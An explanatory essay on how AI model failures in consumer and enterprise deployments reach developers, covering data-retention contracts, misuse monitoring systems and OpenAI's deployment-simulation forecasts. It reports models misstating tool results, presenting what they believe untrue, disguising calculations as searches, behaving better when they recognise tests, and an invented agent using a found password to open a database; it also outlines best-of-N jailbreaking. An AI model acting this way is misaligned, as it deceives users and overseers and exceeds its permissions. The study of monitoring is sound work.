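# Do enterprise deployments reveal or conceal the failures of AI models?

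## How news of a failure gets from use to the developer

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train large language models, programs that produce text, code or actions in response to a written request (a prompt). They sell access to the same models in two ways. Individuals use consumer applications such as ChatGPT or the Claude app, which the company runs itself and offers under consumer terms. Organisations buy access under commercial terms, for their own staff or to build on the model. Both uses count as enterprise deployment.

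Models fail in both settings, for example by giving a false answer or deleting a file that nobody asked them to delete. Only the company that trained the model (the developer) can change it for everyone, so a lasting repair depends on the developer finding out about the failure. Whether it finds out depends a good deal on who stands between it and the end user.

More of the business now runs through such intermediaries than a year ago. OpenAI began 2026 with about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses. By August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, was telling shareholders that businesses brought in most of its revenue, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report. Anthropic has 11,900 business customers that each bring in over $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025, according to Tully's (2026) account of its stock-market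 filing, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Revenue is only a rough guide to where failures happen, since a few heavy business users can outspend many casual ones. Still, a developer that learns of failures mainly through its own app now learns from a smaller share of its business than it used to.

### The routes from model to user

Organisations can use a developer's model through four commercial routes besides the consumer app. They can buy a business subscription, which gives staff a version of the app that the organisation administers. They can connect their own software to the model through the API, an interface for sending requests and receiving answers. They can reach the model through a cloud company such as Amazon. Or they can use a product or service from an integrator, a firm that builds on the model by any of these means. The routes differ in who holds the usage records, which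 are the stored prompts, outputs and tool calls (commands that a model sends to other software) and the data derived from them.

| Route | Who holds usage records | Who deals with the end user |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's consumer app | The developer | The developer |
| Business subscription | The developer, with access for the customer's administrators | Mostly the employer |
| Direct API access | The customer, if it keeps logs, and the developer unless the contract rules that out | The customer |
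| Access through a cloud company | The customer, if it keeps logs, and usually the cloud company if anyone else | The customer |
| Integrator's product | The integrator, plus whoever holds records on the route it buys through | The integrator, or a business it sells to |

Users of a developer's consumer app can report a failure directly to the developer by pressing a button, and the report can include evidence. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), since replaced, when a user rated an answer with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic also received the related conversation.

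A business subscription looks much the same on screen, but the employer stands between the employee and the developer. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may be able to read, share and remove what employees write and see logs of their activity. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require subscribers to tell staff that the organisation can access and control the data they submit. An employee who gets a bad answer may well report it to the IT department first, and the report may never reach the developer.

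End users of a product built on an API may not know whose model is answering. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let customers use its model to power products for their own users, and OpenAI grants its customers the same right. Anthropic also requires the customer to judge whether outputs suit the purpose and to warn users that factual statements may be false and need checking.

The cloud route has grown fastest. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Customers pay the cloud company, and on Amazon's service, Bedrock, the model's developer does not receive any records that Amazon keeps, according to *Data retention*, a page from Amazon's cloud arm, AWS. Amazon's staff do the reviewing even when Anthropic makes human review a condition of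 access, as it does for its recent Claude Fable models.

That arrangement is recent. In June 2026 AWS still offered some models only to customers who let Amazon pass their data to the developer. Anyone judging a deployment should therefore note the date of the page that states the rule, and should not assume that the rule for one model on a cloud service applies to another.

### What can go wrong with a model

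A model failure is behaviour that the developer or the user did not want. Four kinds matter here, mainly because they leave different traces.

Wrong answers are the simplest failures because a single exchange contains all the evidence. But a reader has to know the right answer to notice the error, since a well-written false refund rule looks the same as a correct one.

Harmful actions come from agents, which are models that carry out many-step tasks by operating other software. The conversation may look fine while the damage is in a database or a customer's accounts, and the owner of that system is likely to see it before the developer does. Anthropic wants to sell millions of agents for weeks-long assignments and warns in its stock-market filing that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with them, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. The filing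 also leaves open when an agent's actions would legally bind the organisation that deployed it. That uncertainty gives the organisation a strong reason to find out what its agent did, but perhaps a weaker reason to tell others.

A loss of quality after a developer updates a model or a setting is harder to detect, because no single conversation reveals it. If accuracy falls from 97% to 93%, a business that runs the same task thousands of times a day and measures the results has a fair chance of noticing, but someone who asks the app for a recipe once a week has almost none.

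Some failures affect users' wellbeing or beliefs, as when a person comes to depend on a chatbot or a chatbot keeps confirming a delusion. The evidence is spread over weeks of one person's conversations, each of which may be harmless by itself. The user may be content throughout, and a relative may be the first to notice. These failures are probably more common in consumer apps, where people discuss their private lives, than in a tool for reconciling invoices, though an integrator can also build a companion app.

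Misuse is different because the user intends the harm and won't complain if the model goes along with it. The developer has to look for it, and much of the industry's record-keeping exists for that purpose. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company stores prompts and outputs for its most capable models because some misuse is visible only across many requests.

Records kept for one purpose can be used for another, but they are often poorly suited to it. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, Amazon's abuse-detection store holds only the traffic that an automatic filter has flagged, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A polite question about a refund would not normally trip an abuse filter, so a wrong answer to it would not normally be stored. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Amazon stores all traffic for a time, including the wrong answer, but the automated checks look for abuse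 and would not normally flag it.

### Six steps from failure to repair

For a failure to teach the developer anything, it has to get through the following.

1. **It occurs.** The model produces the unwanted output or action in real use.
2. **Someone or something notices.** This can be the user, a colleague, an injured third party, or an automatic check.
3. **A record exists.** It has to exist still when somebody wants it. A store that empties after 30 days is no help with a complaint in week six, and under zero data retention (a contractual setting under which the developer keeps no prompts or outputs once it has processed a request) the developer never had one.
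4. **The record, or a report, reaches the developer.**
5. **The developer can reproduce the failure.** An output depends on everything that went into the model: the user's words, any documents supplied, the version of the model, and the system prompt, which is the standing set of instructions that the builder of a product places ahead of the user's words. Chance also plays a part, so the same input may give a correct answer on the next try.
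6. **The developer changes something.** It might retrain the model, rewrite the instructions in its own app, add a filter, or at least document the weakness.

The steps need not happen in the order listed. A developer that holds the records can search them and notice failures itself, so nobody needs to pass anything on. In principle, this is the main advantage of the consumer app. With an integrator's product, somebody else has to do the search, and a separate company has to decide whether to take the fourth step.

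### One wrong refund, twice

Suppose a shop gives full refunds within 30 days, except on sale items, which customers may only exchange. A shopper has bought a lamp in the sale. The model reads the shop's returns page, drops the exception, and produces the answer that the lamp qualifies for a refund. (The case is invented.)

In the first version, the shopper asks the developer's consumer app about returning the lamp, and the app looks up the shop's returns page on the web. The shopper posts the lamp back, and nine days later the shop refuses a refund. Nobody knows until then that the app's answer was false, and the news will probably go no further. The shopper may blame the shop's small print, or may blame the app but never go back to the old conversation to press the feedback button. The shop cannot help, because it sees only a customer who misread the rules.

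If the shopper does press the button, the rest is comparatively easy. The developer has the question, the answer and, with luck, the text of the page. It also wrote the system prompt and knows which version of the model was running. But a single complaint about a lamp doesn't justify an engineer's time, so the developer will act only if someone notices a hundred other complaints in which the model also left an exception out of a policy.

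In the second version, the shop has a support assistant on its own website, bought from an integrator that reaches the model through a cloud company. The shopper asks the same question and gets the same answer, but the promise now appears under the shop's name, so the shopper sends the shop a screenshot. The shop's staff know the refund rule well, and by the third screenshot in a week they have understood the problem and called the integrator, which finds the exchanges in its logs. So far, this deployment has revealed the failure much better than the consumer app did.

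The integrator then adds a line to its system prompt saying that sale items are for exchange only, tests it, and closes the ticket. This is good service for the shop, but the model hasn't changed, and it may still drop the exception from a hotel's cancellation policy in another firm's product. The developer doesn't hear about the failure. Anthropic's commercial terms leave feedback to the customer's discretion, but require prompt notice if the customer believes someone has broken into its account.

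An integrator that wanted to report the failure, having already worked around it, would first have to establish that the model was at fault, since its own search software might have supplied an outdated returns page. It would then have to send the developer everything needed to reproduce the answer, because the developer cannot look up the exchange in Amazon's records. That would mean disclosing the system prompt, which the integrator may regard as a trade secret, and the shopper's words and the shop's data, which it may have promised to keep confidential.

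Small changes to this example would affect whether and how anyone notices the error. If the assistant were an agent that could pay out refunds, the error would show up in the shop's accounts even if no shopper wrote in. If the assistant had handled sale items correctly until an update in March, an integrator that reruns a fixed set of test questions after each update might catch the error before any shopper did, and would have an obvious reason to ask the developer what had changed. If the model instead wrongly denied a refund, the shopper would probably keep the lamp, and no money would move and no dispute would start on either route. That failure is at least as harmful to the shopper as the one that produced the screenshots, but only someone who checked the answers against the rule would find it.

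### Two meanings of enterprise-first release

People use "enterprise-first" for two largely unrelated policies. One is selling mainly to businesses. This commercial position lasts for years and affects every step above, because it determines who the users are and who hears from them.

It can also describe the staged release of a single model, which goes to selected organisations before the public gets it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are a partial example. Anthropic lists Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as open only to approved partners, while the Fable models listed on the same dates are available in its apps and on the cloud services. The example is partial because no public release had followed by November 2026 for Mythos 5, which was first listed that June. A staged release might let a small group of known organisations find faults while few people are exposed to them, provided that those organisations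 use the model in ways that bring the faults out and then report them.

"Enterprise-first" can mean that a developer earns most of its money from businesses or that it gives them each new model first. A developer that earns most of its money from businesses can still put each new model into its consumer app on the first day, and one that earns most of its money from a consumer app can let a few partners try each model beforehand. Under both meanings, the case for enterprise-first release as a way of learning about safety depends on whether the business or the consumer route loses news of fewer failures between use and the developer, and on which kinds of failure each route loses.

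## What the contract lets the developer see

Two of the six steps from failure to repair depend directly on the contract: whether a record exists and whether the developer can access it. The data terms are therefore the first thing to read when judging a deployment. These terms, often spread across separate documents, cover whether the developer may train on the data, how long it stores the data, whether its software scans the data, and whether its staff may read any of it. A contract may allow one of these uses and forbid another.

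### Four separate promises

OpenAI may train on a consumer's conversations unless that person opts out, but it does not train on an API customer's data unless the customer opts in. The API rule dates from March 2023, according to OpenAI's *Your data*, which sets out the API's data terms. Similarly, Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission.

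Neither promise limits storage. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. During that time it may hold copies of a hospital's patient notes, even if it does not train on them.

A developer that cannot train on the data can still learn from it. If a stored exchange shows the model omitting the exception from a returns policy, an engineer could write fifty new examples of the same kind and train the model on those. The stated purpose for storing the data is more likely to be an obstacle than the ban on training. OpenAI says it needs its logs to enforce its policies and mitigate harmful uses, which covers a search for a fraudster much more clearly than a search for bad refund advice. Zero data retention (ZDR) rules out this kind of learning because it leaves the engineer no exchanges to read.

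Developers automatically scan text in almost all deployments, even where they don't store it. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* allows the company to monitor any content that consumers submit, in order to prevent fraud and misuse. For API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI's software still evaluates each exchange while processing it. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as harmful or harmless) even for customers with an ordinary ZDR agreement, so a label for an exchange can remain after the text is gone.

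Classifiers can also change what the model does. Anthropic says in *Building safeguards for Claude* that it can automatically add instructions to the system prompt if a classifier suspects that a user wants spam or malware. An integrator that logs only its own system prompt might then be unable to reproduce an odd answer and not know why.

Staff see far less than software does. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read a business customer's stored conversations with the models it treats as its most capable, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it as potentially harmful, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

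Consumer products store data by default. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its free and paid consumer plans. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that OpenAI has never offered zero data retention on consumer ChatGPT plans. This helps explain why some research on how models behave in real use relies only on consumer data.

Google's Gemini models come with ZDR through Vertex, its cloud platform for businesses, but not through AI Studio, its lighter service for software developers, according to Concentrate AI, a firm that routes requests to many companies' models. A third party's documentation is weak evidence of Google's terms, so a buyer should confirm this in Google's own contract. If the distinction holds, a team that builds a prototype on one service and then moves to the other may be wrong about what Google keeps.

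### OpenAI's default and the exceptions to it

OpenAI's 30-day logs can contain prompts, answers and data derived from them, such as a classifier's outputs. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. Customers can apply for an exception, which OpenAI must approve. Its API terms now describe six arrangements.

| API setting | What happens to prompts and answers | Can OpenAI's staff read them? |
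|---|---|---|
| Default | OpenAI logs them for up to 30 days | The terms do not rule it out |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | OpenAI leaves them out of the abuse logs, but some features still store them | Not through the abuse logs |
| Zero Data Retention | OpenAI leaves them out of the abuse logs and also switches off optional storage on its main text endpoints | No |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer stores them, and OpenAI's software checks them | No |
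| Private Retention | OpenAI keeps them in encrypted logs | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep those that its classifiers flag | Yes, if flagged |

As an exception to all these settings, OpenAI keeps an image for manual review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in it, because OpenAI has a legal duty to report such material.

OpenAI can move a customer to Private Retention or Safety Retention even if the customer hasn't requested it. It reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers after telling them in writing. For Safety Retention, it must also have a reasonable need to investigate or prevent severe risks. A ZDR agreement signed in March may therefore not cover a model released in October, so anyone checking the contract also needs to see any later notices.

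A ZDR setting also doesn't cover every product feature. OpenAI's interfaces for uploading files, running requests in batches and storing long conversations are not eligible for ZDR, and they may keep content until the customer deletes it. A firm with ZDR in its contract can still leave months of material with OpenAI because a programmer used the batch service to save money. The mistake becomes apparent when someone retrieves from OpenAI an exchange that should no longer exist.

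Customers approved for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring also become responsible for making sure that their users follow OpenAI's policies. This is reasonable, given how little OpenAI can then see, but if a customer keeps no logs of its own, nobody can investigate problems.

### When access runs through a cloud company

Buying access to a model through a cloud company adds a second set of terms, which are hard to infer from product names. Amazon sells access to Claude through Bedrock, where retained data stays with Amazon, and through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles retained data under the same controls as for its direct customers. Two teams in one company could therefore both use Claude through Amazon, with Anthropic holding records from only one of them.

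Data retained through Google's cloud service stays with Google. For Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic explains how to turn on retention for a subscription but does not say where the retained data is stored.

According to an answer on Microsoft Learn's *Enable zero data retention*, ZDR for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud stops Microsoft's logging of prompts and its human review, but doesn't affect the customer's own application logs, traces, chat histories or document indexes. Microsoft's terms therefore allow a customer looking for failures to keep everything it needs to reproduce a wrong answer.

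When a model is free for anyone to download and run, its developer is often not a party to the customer's contract. Bedrock, for instance, offers Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models with ZDR, and Concentrate AI notes that the companies offering ZDR on a model often don't include its developer. No term in a customer's contract with Amazon for Bedrock could let Meta see how the customer uses Llama, since Meta isn't a party to that contract.

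### The retention dispute of 2026

Until June 2026, a business that qualified for ZDR could usually have it on any model. On 9 June, Anthropic ended that option for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it named "Covered Models", and required prompts and outputs to be retained for 30 days on every platform that offered them. The change affected customers who had negotiated not to have their data kept, and who presumably cared most about retention. Nothing changed for consumers or for the many businesses whose data Anthropic already kept.

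Anthropic's reason was that some misuse shows only across many requests. One of its examples is "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. A system that checks each request and then discards it cannot detect repeated attempts by the same person. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of many tasks that look harmless individually.

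Later evidence supports this. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The case supports comparing requests over time more strongly than it supports having the developer hold the data, which was customers' main objection.

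CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the new models because storing proprietary data in this way would breach privacy rules, including the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. That claim is probably too broad, since the GDPR doesn't forbid a supplier to store personal data for 30 days if there is a lawful reason. But the requirement did place a practical burden on firms, which told Anthropic that adding another company as a holder of sensitive data meant notifying all their customers and updating contracts.

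On 19 August OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most advanced models and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system it was then testing with early customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) agrees almost entirely with Anthropic's diagnosis that serious risks may show only across several interactions and that checks on single requests miss them. The two companies differed over who should hold the text. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia put it in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026).

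That difference lasted less than two weeks. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which keeps the monitoring but moves the data to storage the customer controls. Anthropic said it had developed the system with more than 100 customers. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR.

For those customers, Anthropic now went without the monitoring across requests that it had called necessary in June, although its real-time classifiers kept running. It may have judged the extra risk tolerable for a few months among customers it had vetted, or it may have been losing too much business. The stopgap covers only a customer's "own internal business applications", and Anthropic can change or withdraw it. An integrator can extend it to its own business customers only under terms agreed with Anthropic. So on Anthropic's newest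 models, a bank's internal tool may leave no record with Anthropic, while a product that an integrator sells to the public still does.

Both systems are now past the announcement stage. EFS entered public beta on 23 November, as *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that day. It works for customers who buy from Anthropic directly or use Claude through Amazon or Google. Support for Microsoft Foundry, which was also on the September list, was still to come. The 30-day rule remains the default for every Covered Model, including Fable 5.2, which became one on 9 November. A customer outside the beta and without the stopgap is therefore still under the June terms.

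OpenAI had promised to start its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Its API terms now list ZDR with Private Safety Processing among the available settings and refer customers to an appendix of the white paper for details of Private Retention. The terms also allow OpenAI to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models. Its August promise to "continue to offer ZDR" therefore fairly describes its general policy but does not guarantee ZDR to any one customer.

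### How the two monitoring systems work

Suppose a bank runs a coding agent overnight. The agent comes across a password in a settings file and uses it to open a customer database that nobody asked it to touch. (This case is invented too.)

Under ZDR with Private Safety Processing, the bank keeps the agent's prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls. In the Private Retention version, OpenAI stores them. With EFS, they go into the bank's cloud account, and neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer. The bank pays for the storage.

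In August OpenAI said that where it stores the content itself, the customer would control the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff would have no copy. EFS also lets the bank use its own keys, but the bank has to switch this on. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options in EFS, and a customer can choose one without the others. Knowing that a customer uses EFS is therefore not enough to determine what Anthropic can see.

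OpenAI's software looks for patterns across related interactions. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as using stolen credentials or trying to develop cyber or biological weapons. Both need readable text, so the encryption has to give the software access without giving it to staff.

Tetali, who leads OpenAI's team for privacy-preserving infrastructure, discusses two technical ways to do this in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator can't inspect, and remote attestation lets an outsider verify which program is running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Gogia also thought the architecture was feasible and expected the difficulty to be in verifying it. It is useful for a customer to know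 whether such a mechanism keeps staff out or only a company rule does.

If OpenAI's software detects the bank's problem, OpenAI receives a category and a severity but none of the text, and the bank receives the full alert. EFS instead creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which the bank can collect from its own storage or through an API and feed into its security software. A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the bank has to look up the exchange in its own records. If the bank uses Claude through Bedrock or Google's own service, the cloud company runs the whole process and the data never leaves that company's environment.

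**Review.** In both systems the customer investigates. OpenAI can use its signal to decide whether to act against an account, and the bank can send more information if it wants to appeal. With fully automated review under EFS, no one at Anthropic reads the flagged material, so "the alert queue is now yours to staff", as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* put it. A large bank has people for this, but a 30-person software company may have one engineer who checks the queue once a week.

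### What would reach the developer about a failure

The bank's agent is a case of model failure. Both companies designed these systems mainly to catch misuse, but also to catch some model failures. OpenAI gives the example of a system that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. Pogorelec reported that EFS can flag agents that exceed their users' intentions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

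OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that alerts API customers when a model may have misbehaved. OpenAI sorts the alerts into possible unintended data transfer, unintended data access, unintended destructive activity, and "other". Each alert includes an identifier for the request, which the customer can use to find the work in its own records. The field that would explain the alert is empty for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), and for everyone else it contains only a description of the category.

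OpenAI could learn from such labels without reading anyone's data. If the number of alerts about destructive activity per million requests doubled after an update, OpenAI would have good reason to suspect the update. It could compare models in the same way. However, OpenAI describes the signal from Private Safety Processing as a basis for enforcement, and has not promised to compile or publish such counts. A safety lead could reasonably ask whether it does.

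The developer can't work out a fix from counts alone. "Unintended data access" covers both the bank's agent with its borrowed password and an agent that opened the wrong shared folder because two folders had similar names. The first case might call for retraining and the second for a clearer tool description. To tell them apart, OpenAI would need the instructions, the tool calls and the contents of the settings file, all of which the bank holds. If the bank kept no logs, no one can use the identifier in the alert to look up what happened.

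Anthropic's position is probably weaker, at least with fully automated review. The flags go to the customer, and Anthropic does not use the content to train models or improve the classifiers that do the flagging. Anthropic hasn't made clear whether it counts EFS flags, though it keeps classifier results under its ordinary ZDR terms. When Amazon or Google runs the safeguards, Anthropic may learn about the bank's agent only if someone decides to tell it.

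EFS gives up some evidence that was available under the June rule, which let an approved reviewer at Anthropic open a flagged conversation and see what the agent had done and in what order. That evidence is valuable when a failure is rare, serious and hard to provoke in a test.

The dispute made little difference for the other kinds of failure. Abuse classifiers are not built to catch wrong answers or a gradual loss of quality, so reviewers would have had no reason to look under either regime. The developer would have needed permission to search the store for ordinary mistakes, and neither side was arguing about that. Privacy limits can slow engineers down even when they know something is wrong, as happened in one of Anthropic's own bug hunts.

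A system that reads across requests would in principle be well suited to detecting harm to a user's wellbeing, but neither company names such harm among the targets of its new system. The software would first need to link requests from the same person. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends that integrators attach an identifier for each end user, but does not require it. Without one, the software may be unable to distinguish a companion app's 50,000 users from a single customer.

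### The customers' case for confidentiality

Customers have good reasons not to let the developer keep more of their data. Much of what they hold belongs to other people, and rules often specify who may see it. Firms told Anthropic that examples include privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. A lawyer cannot waive a client's confidentiality so that a software supplier can learn from the file. These firms also have staff with the training and clearance to review such material, while a reviewer at an AI company normally has neither.

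A central store also creates a security risk, because thirty days of prompts from many banks and hospitals would attract thieves, however well the developer guarded them. Most of the people whose records were in the store would not know it existed.

Confidentiality may also deprive the developer of less knowledge than it seems to, because customers who need ZDR often would not deploy the model without it. Under the June rule, these customers could stay on older Claude models, and Anthropic learned nothing about how Fable 5 failed from those who did. One firm that helped design EFS said the safeguards let it use AI in parts of its business where it previously could not, so failures there will at least be visible to someone.

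The customer may be better placed than the developer to recognise failures. The bank knows which databases its agent was supposed to use, while Anthropic would have to guess. EFS also requires customers to store data that some might otherwise have deleted, and they can do so under their own retention policies, as The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* noted. If the bank keeps records for a year, it can still find the evidence for a complaint made months later. A record is therefore more likely to exist under either new system than under plain ZDR, but the customer decides whether to share it.

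In the contract, a customer could agree to send the developer a cleaned-up account of any confirmed case in which an agent exceeded its instructions. The account would include the model version, the tools the agent had, the order of its actions, and an invented stand-in for the confidential content. Preparing it would take some of the customer's staff time, and the stand-in might not trigger the same behaviour. But the developer would have something to test, which it doesn't get from a report of only the category and severity. Broader sharing is soon restricted by the liability and confidentiality clauses that govern what firms tell one another.

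A simple test will show whether people have understood the contract. The customer, the cloud company and the developer are each asked whether they still have a real request from ten days ago, who could open it, and on what grounds, and then asked the same about a request from 40 days ago. If the customer answers that the developer must have the request, but the developer does not keep it under its own terms, a failure in that deployment will leave nothing for anyone to investigate.

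## Finding failures in usage records

Even when a contract lets the developer keep and use records, users won't have complained about most of the failures in them. The developer has to find a few bad answers among hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones, far more than its staff could read, so OpenAI and Anthropic have models read the conversations. Both companies have published details of their methods. Their best evidence comes from consumer conversations and from products they built themselves.

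### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, which uses conversations with an old model to estimate how often a new one will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes the model's answer and everything after it.
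2. The unreleased model answers the message instead.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI hasn't seen before.
4. A grading model checks the answers for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

For the shopper who asked a consumer app about returning a lamp, the developer would keep the question, remove the answer that promised a refund, and have the new model answer instead. The new model would have to look up the shop's returns page. If the shop had rewritten the page since, the replay would no longer match the original.

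OpenAI ran the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, its coding agent Codex, its own employees and Temporary Chats. For technical reasons, it also excluded every conversation with an attached file. A lot of office work starts with an attached file, so the sample probably under-represents work use even among consumers.

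The graders looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven concern unwanted content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. The list leaves out most ordinary mistakes. For example, "Fabricated facts" covers only claims that the model calls untrue in its written reasoning. A model that overlooked the exception for sale items would probably pass, although a strict grader might decide that it had presented incomplete information as complete. OpenAI could add a category for misread policies, but the grader would then need to know the right answer in each case.

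Models often recognise ordinary safety tests and may behave better as a result. Replaying real conversations also avoids this problem. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 99% to 100% of the traditional tests in the comparison. Developers without usable records have to rely more on traditional tests.

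### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast of how often a behaviour would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

OpenAI compared Deployment Simulation with its usual test, which uses difficult prompts that have caused trouble before. Among the behaviours both methods covered, 13 became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted seven.

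The simulation did less well against the much simpler method of assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions were closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better overall on the statistical test the researchers had chosen in advance. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer on eight. A safety team most needs to know about these behaviours, but it can't tell beforehand which they will be.

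The results for individual behaviours varied widely. The rates below are per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning marks as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

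OpenAI predicted the tripling of false reports about tools almost exactly. For each of the other three behaviours, it predicted a lower rate than the old model's, but the actual rate was higher. A team relying on the forecast for emotional dependence would have expected no problem just before the rate more than doubled.

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool to do sums but presents this as a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says its automated audit would have caught it before release. This is the best evidence that the method can find a failure nobody was looking for, but it is a single case, tested in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common. When OpenAI ran the audit on real conversations with GPT-5.4, it found no new kind of failure.

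The updated GPT-5.4 forecasts were also made after the model's release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved their system after the model came out, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The new forecasts are a fair test of the method, but OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release the model.

Most of the largest errors arose because the replay differed from the real product, for example in how tools behaved. Changes in what users asked mattered less. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the replay had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A developer can fix the mismatch for its own app, since it controls the app's search tool and system prompt. For an integrator's product, the developer would have to imitate software it has never seen, so forecasts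 would probably be worse unless the integrator helped.

A buyer who receives such a forecast should ask which traffic it was based on and how accurate earlier forecasts were. If the developer can only answer for its consumer app, the forecast may be useful for a general office assistant, but it is weak evidence about an agent that processes insurance claims.

### Substitutes for business records

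Agent tasks are harder to replay than conversations. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on files or databases that have since changed. The developer also can't safely test an unreleased model on a live system, because it might delete something.

OpenAI addressed this by having another model simulate the tools. It tested this on about 120,000 tasks that its own employees had given to Codex. A judging model compared the real and simulated runs and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, after OpenAI gave the simulator the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services.

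OpenAI then replayed tasks that employees had done with GPT-5.4 to see how GPT-5.5 would behave, with its own employees standing in for a business customer's, and found GPT-5.5 more misaligned in most categories. The experiment makes it plausible that a developer could forecast how agents will fail inside a company, but the company would have to hand over its code and tool results, which many customers would refuse to do. Programmers at an AI company also probably use agents differently than a hospital's billing office does.

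People outside the developer can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to ChatGPT. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with its recent models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent records. A regulator or a large customer could therefore get a rough idea of how a model behaves in ordinary chat without access to private data.

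WildChat is a poor guide to how agents behave. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found errors about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as falsely promising to work in the background. This isn't surprising, since about two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

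The same problem may affect a developer's own consumer records. ChatGPT conversations are more recent than those in WildChat, but they contain far fewer agent tasks than Codex records do. OpenAI hasn't published a test of whether ChatGPT conversations predict failures among API customers. Without such a test, a buyer has no good reason to assume that a low rate of misbehaviour in the consumer app carries over to an agent with access to company accounts.

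### Looking for users whose mood worsens

OpenAI can also find unreported failures by looking at how people react. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had models search ChatGPT conversations for users who became more upset or discouraged as they went on. The models then considered whether ChatGPT had caused this, and grouped similar cases. Again, OpenAI used only conversations that users' settings allowed it to use.

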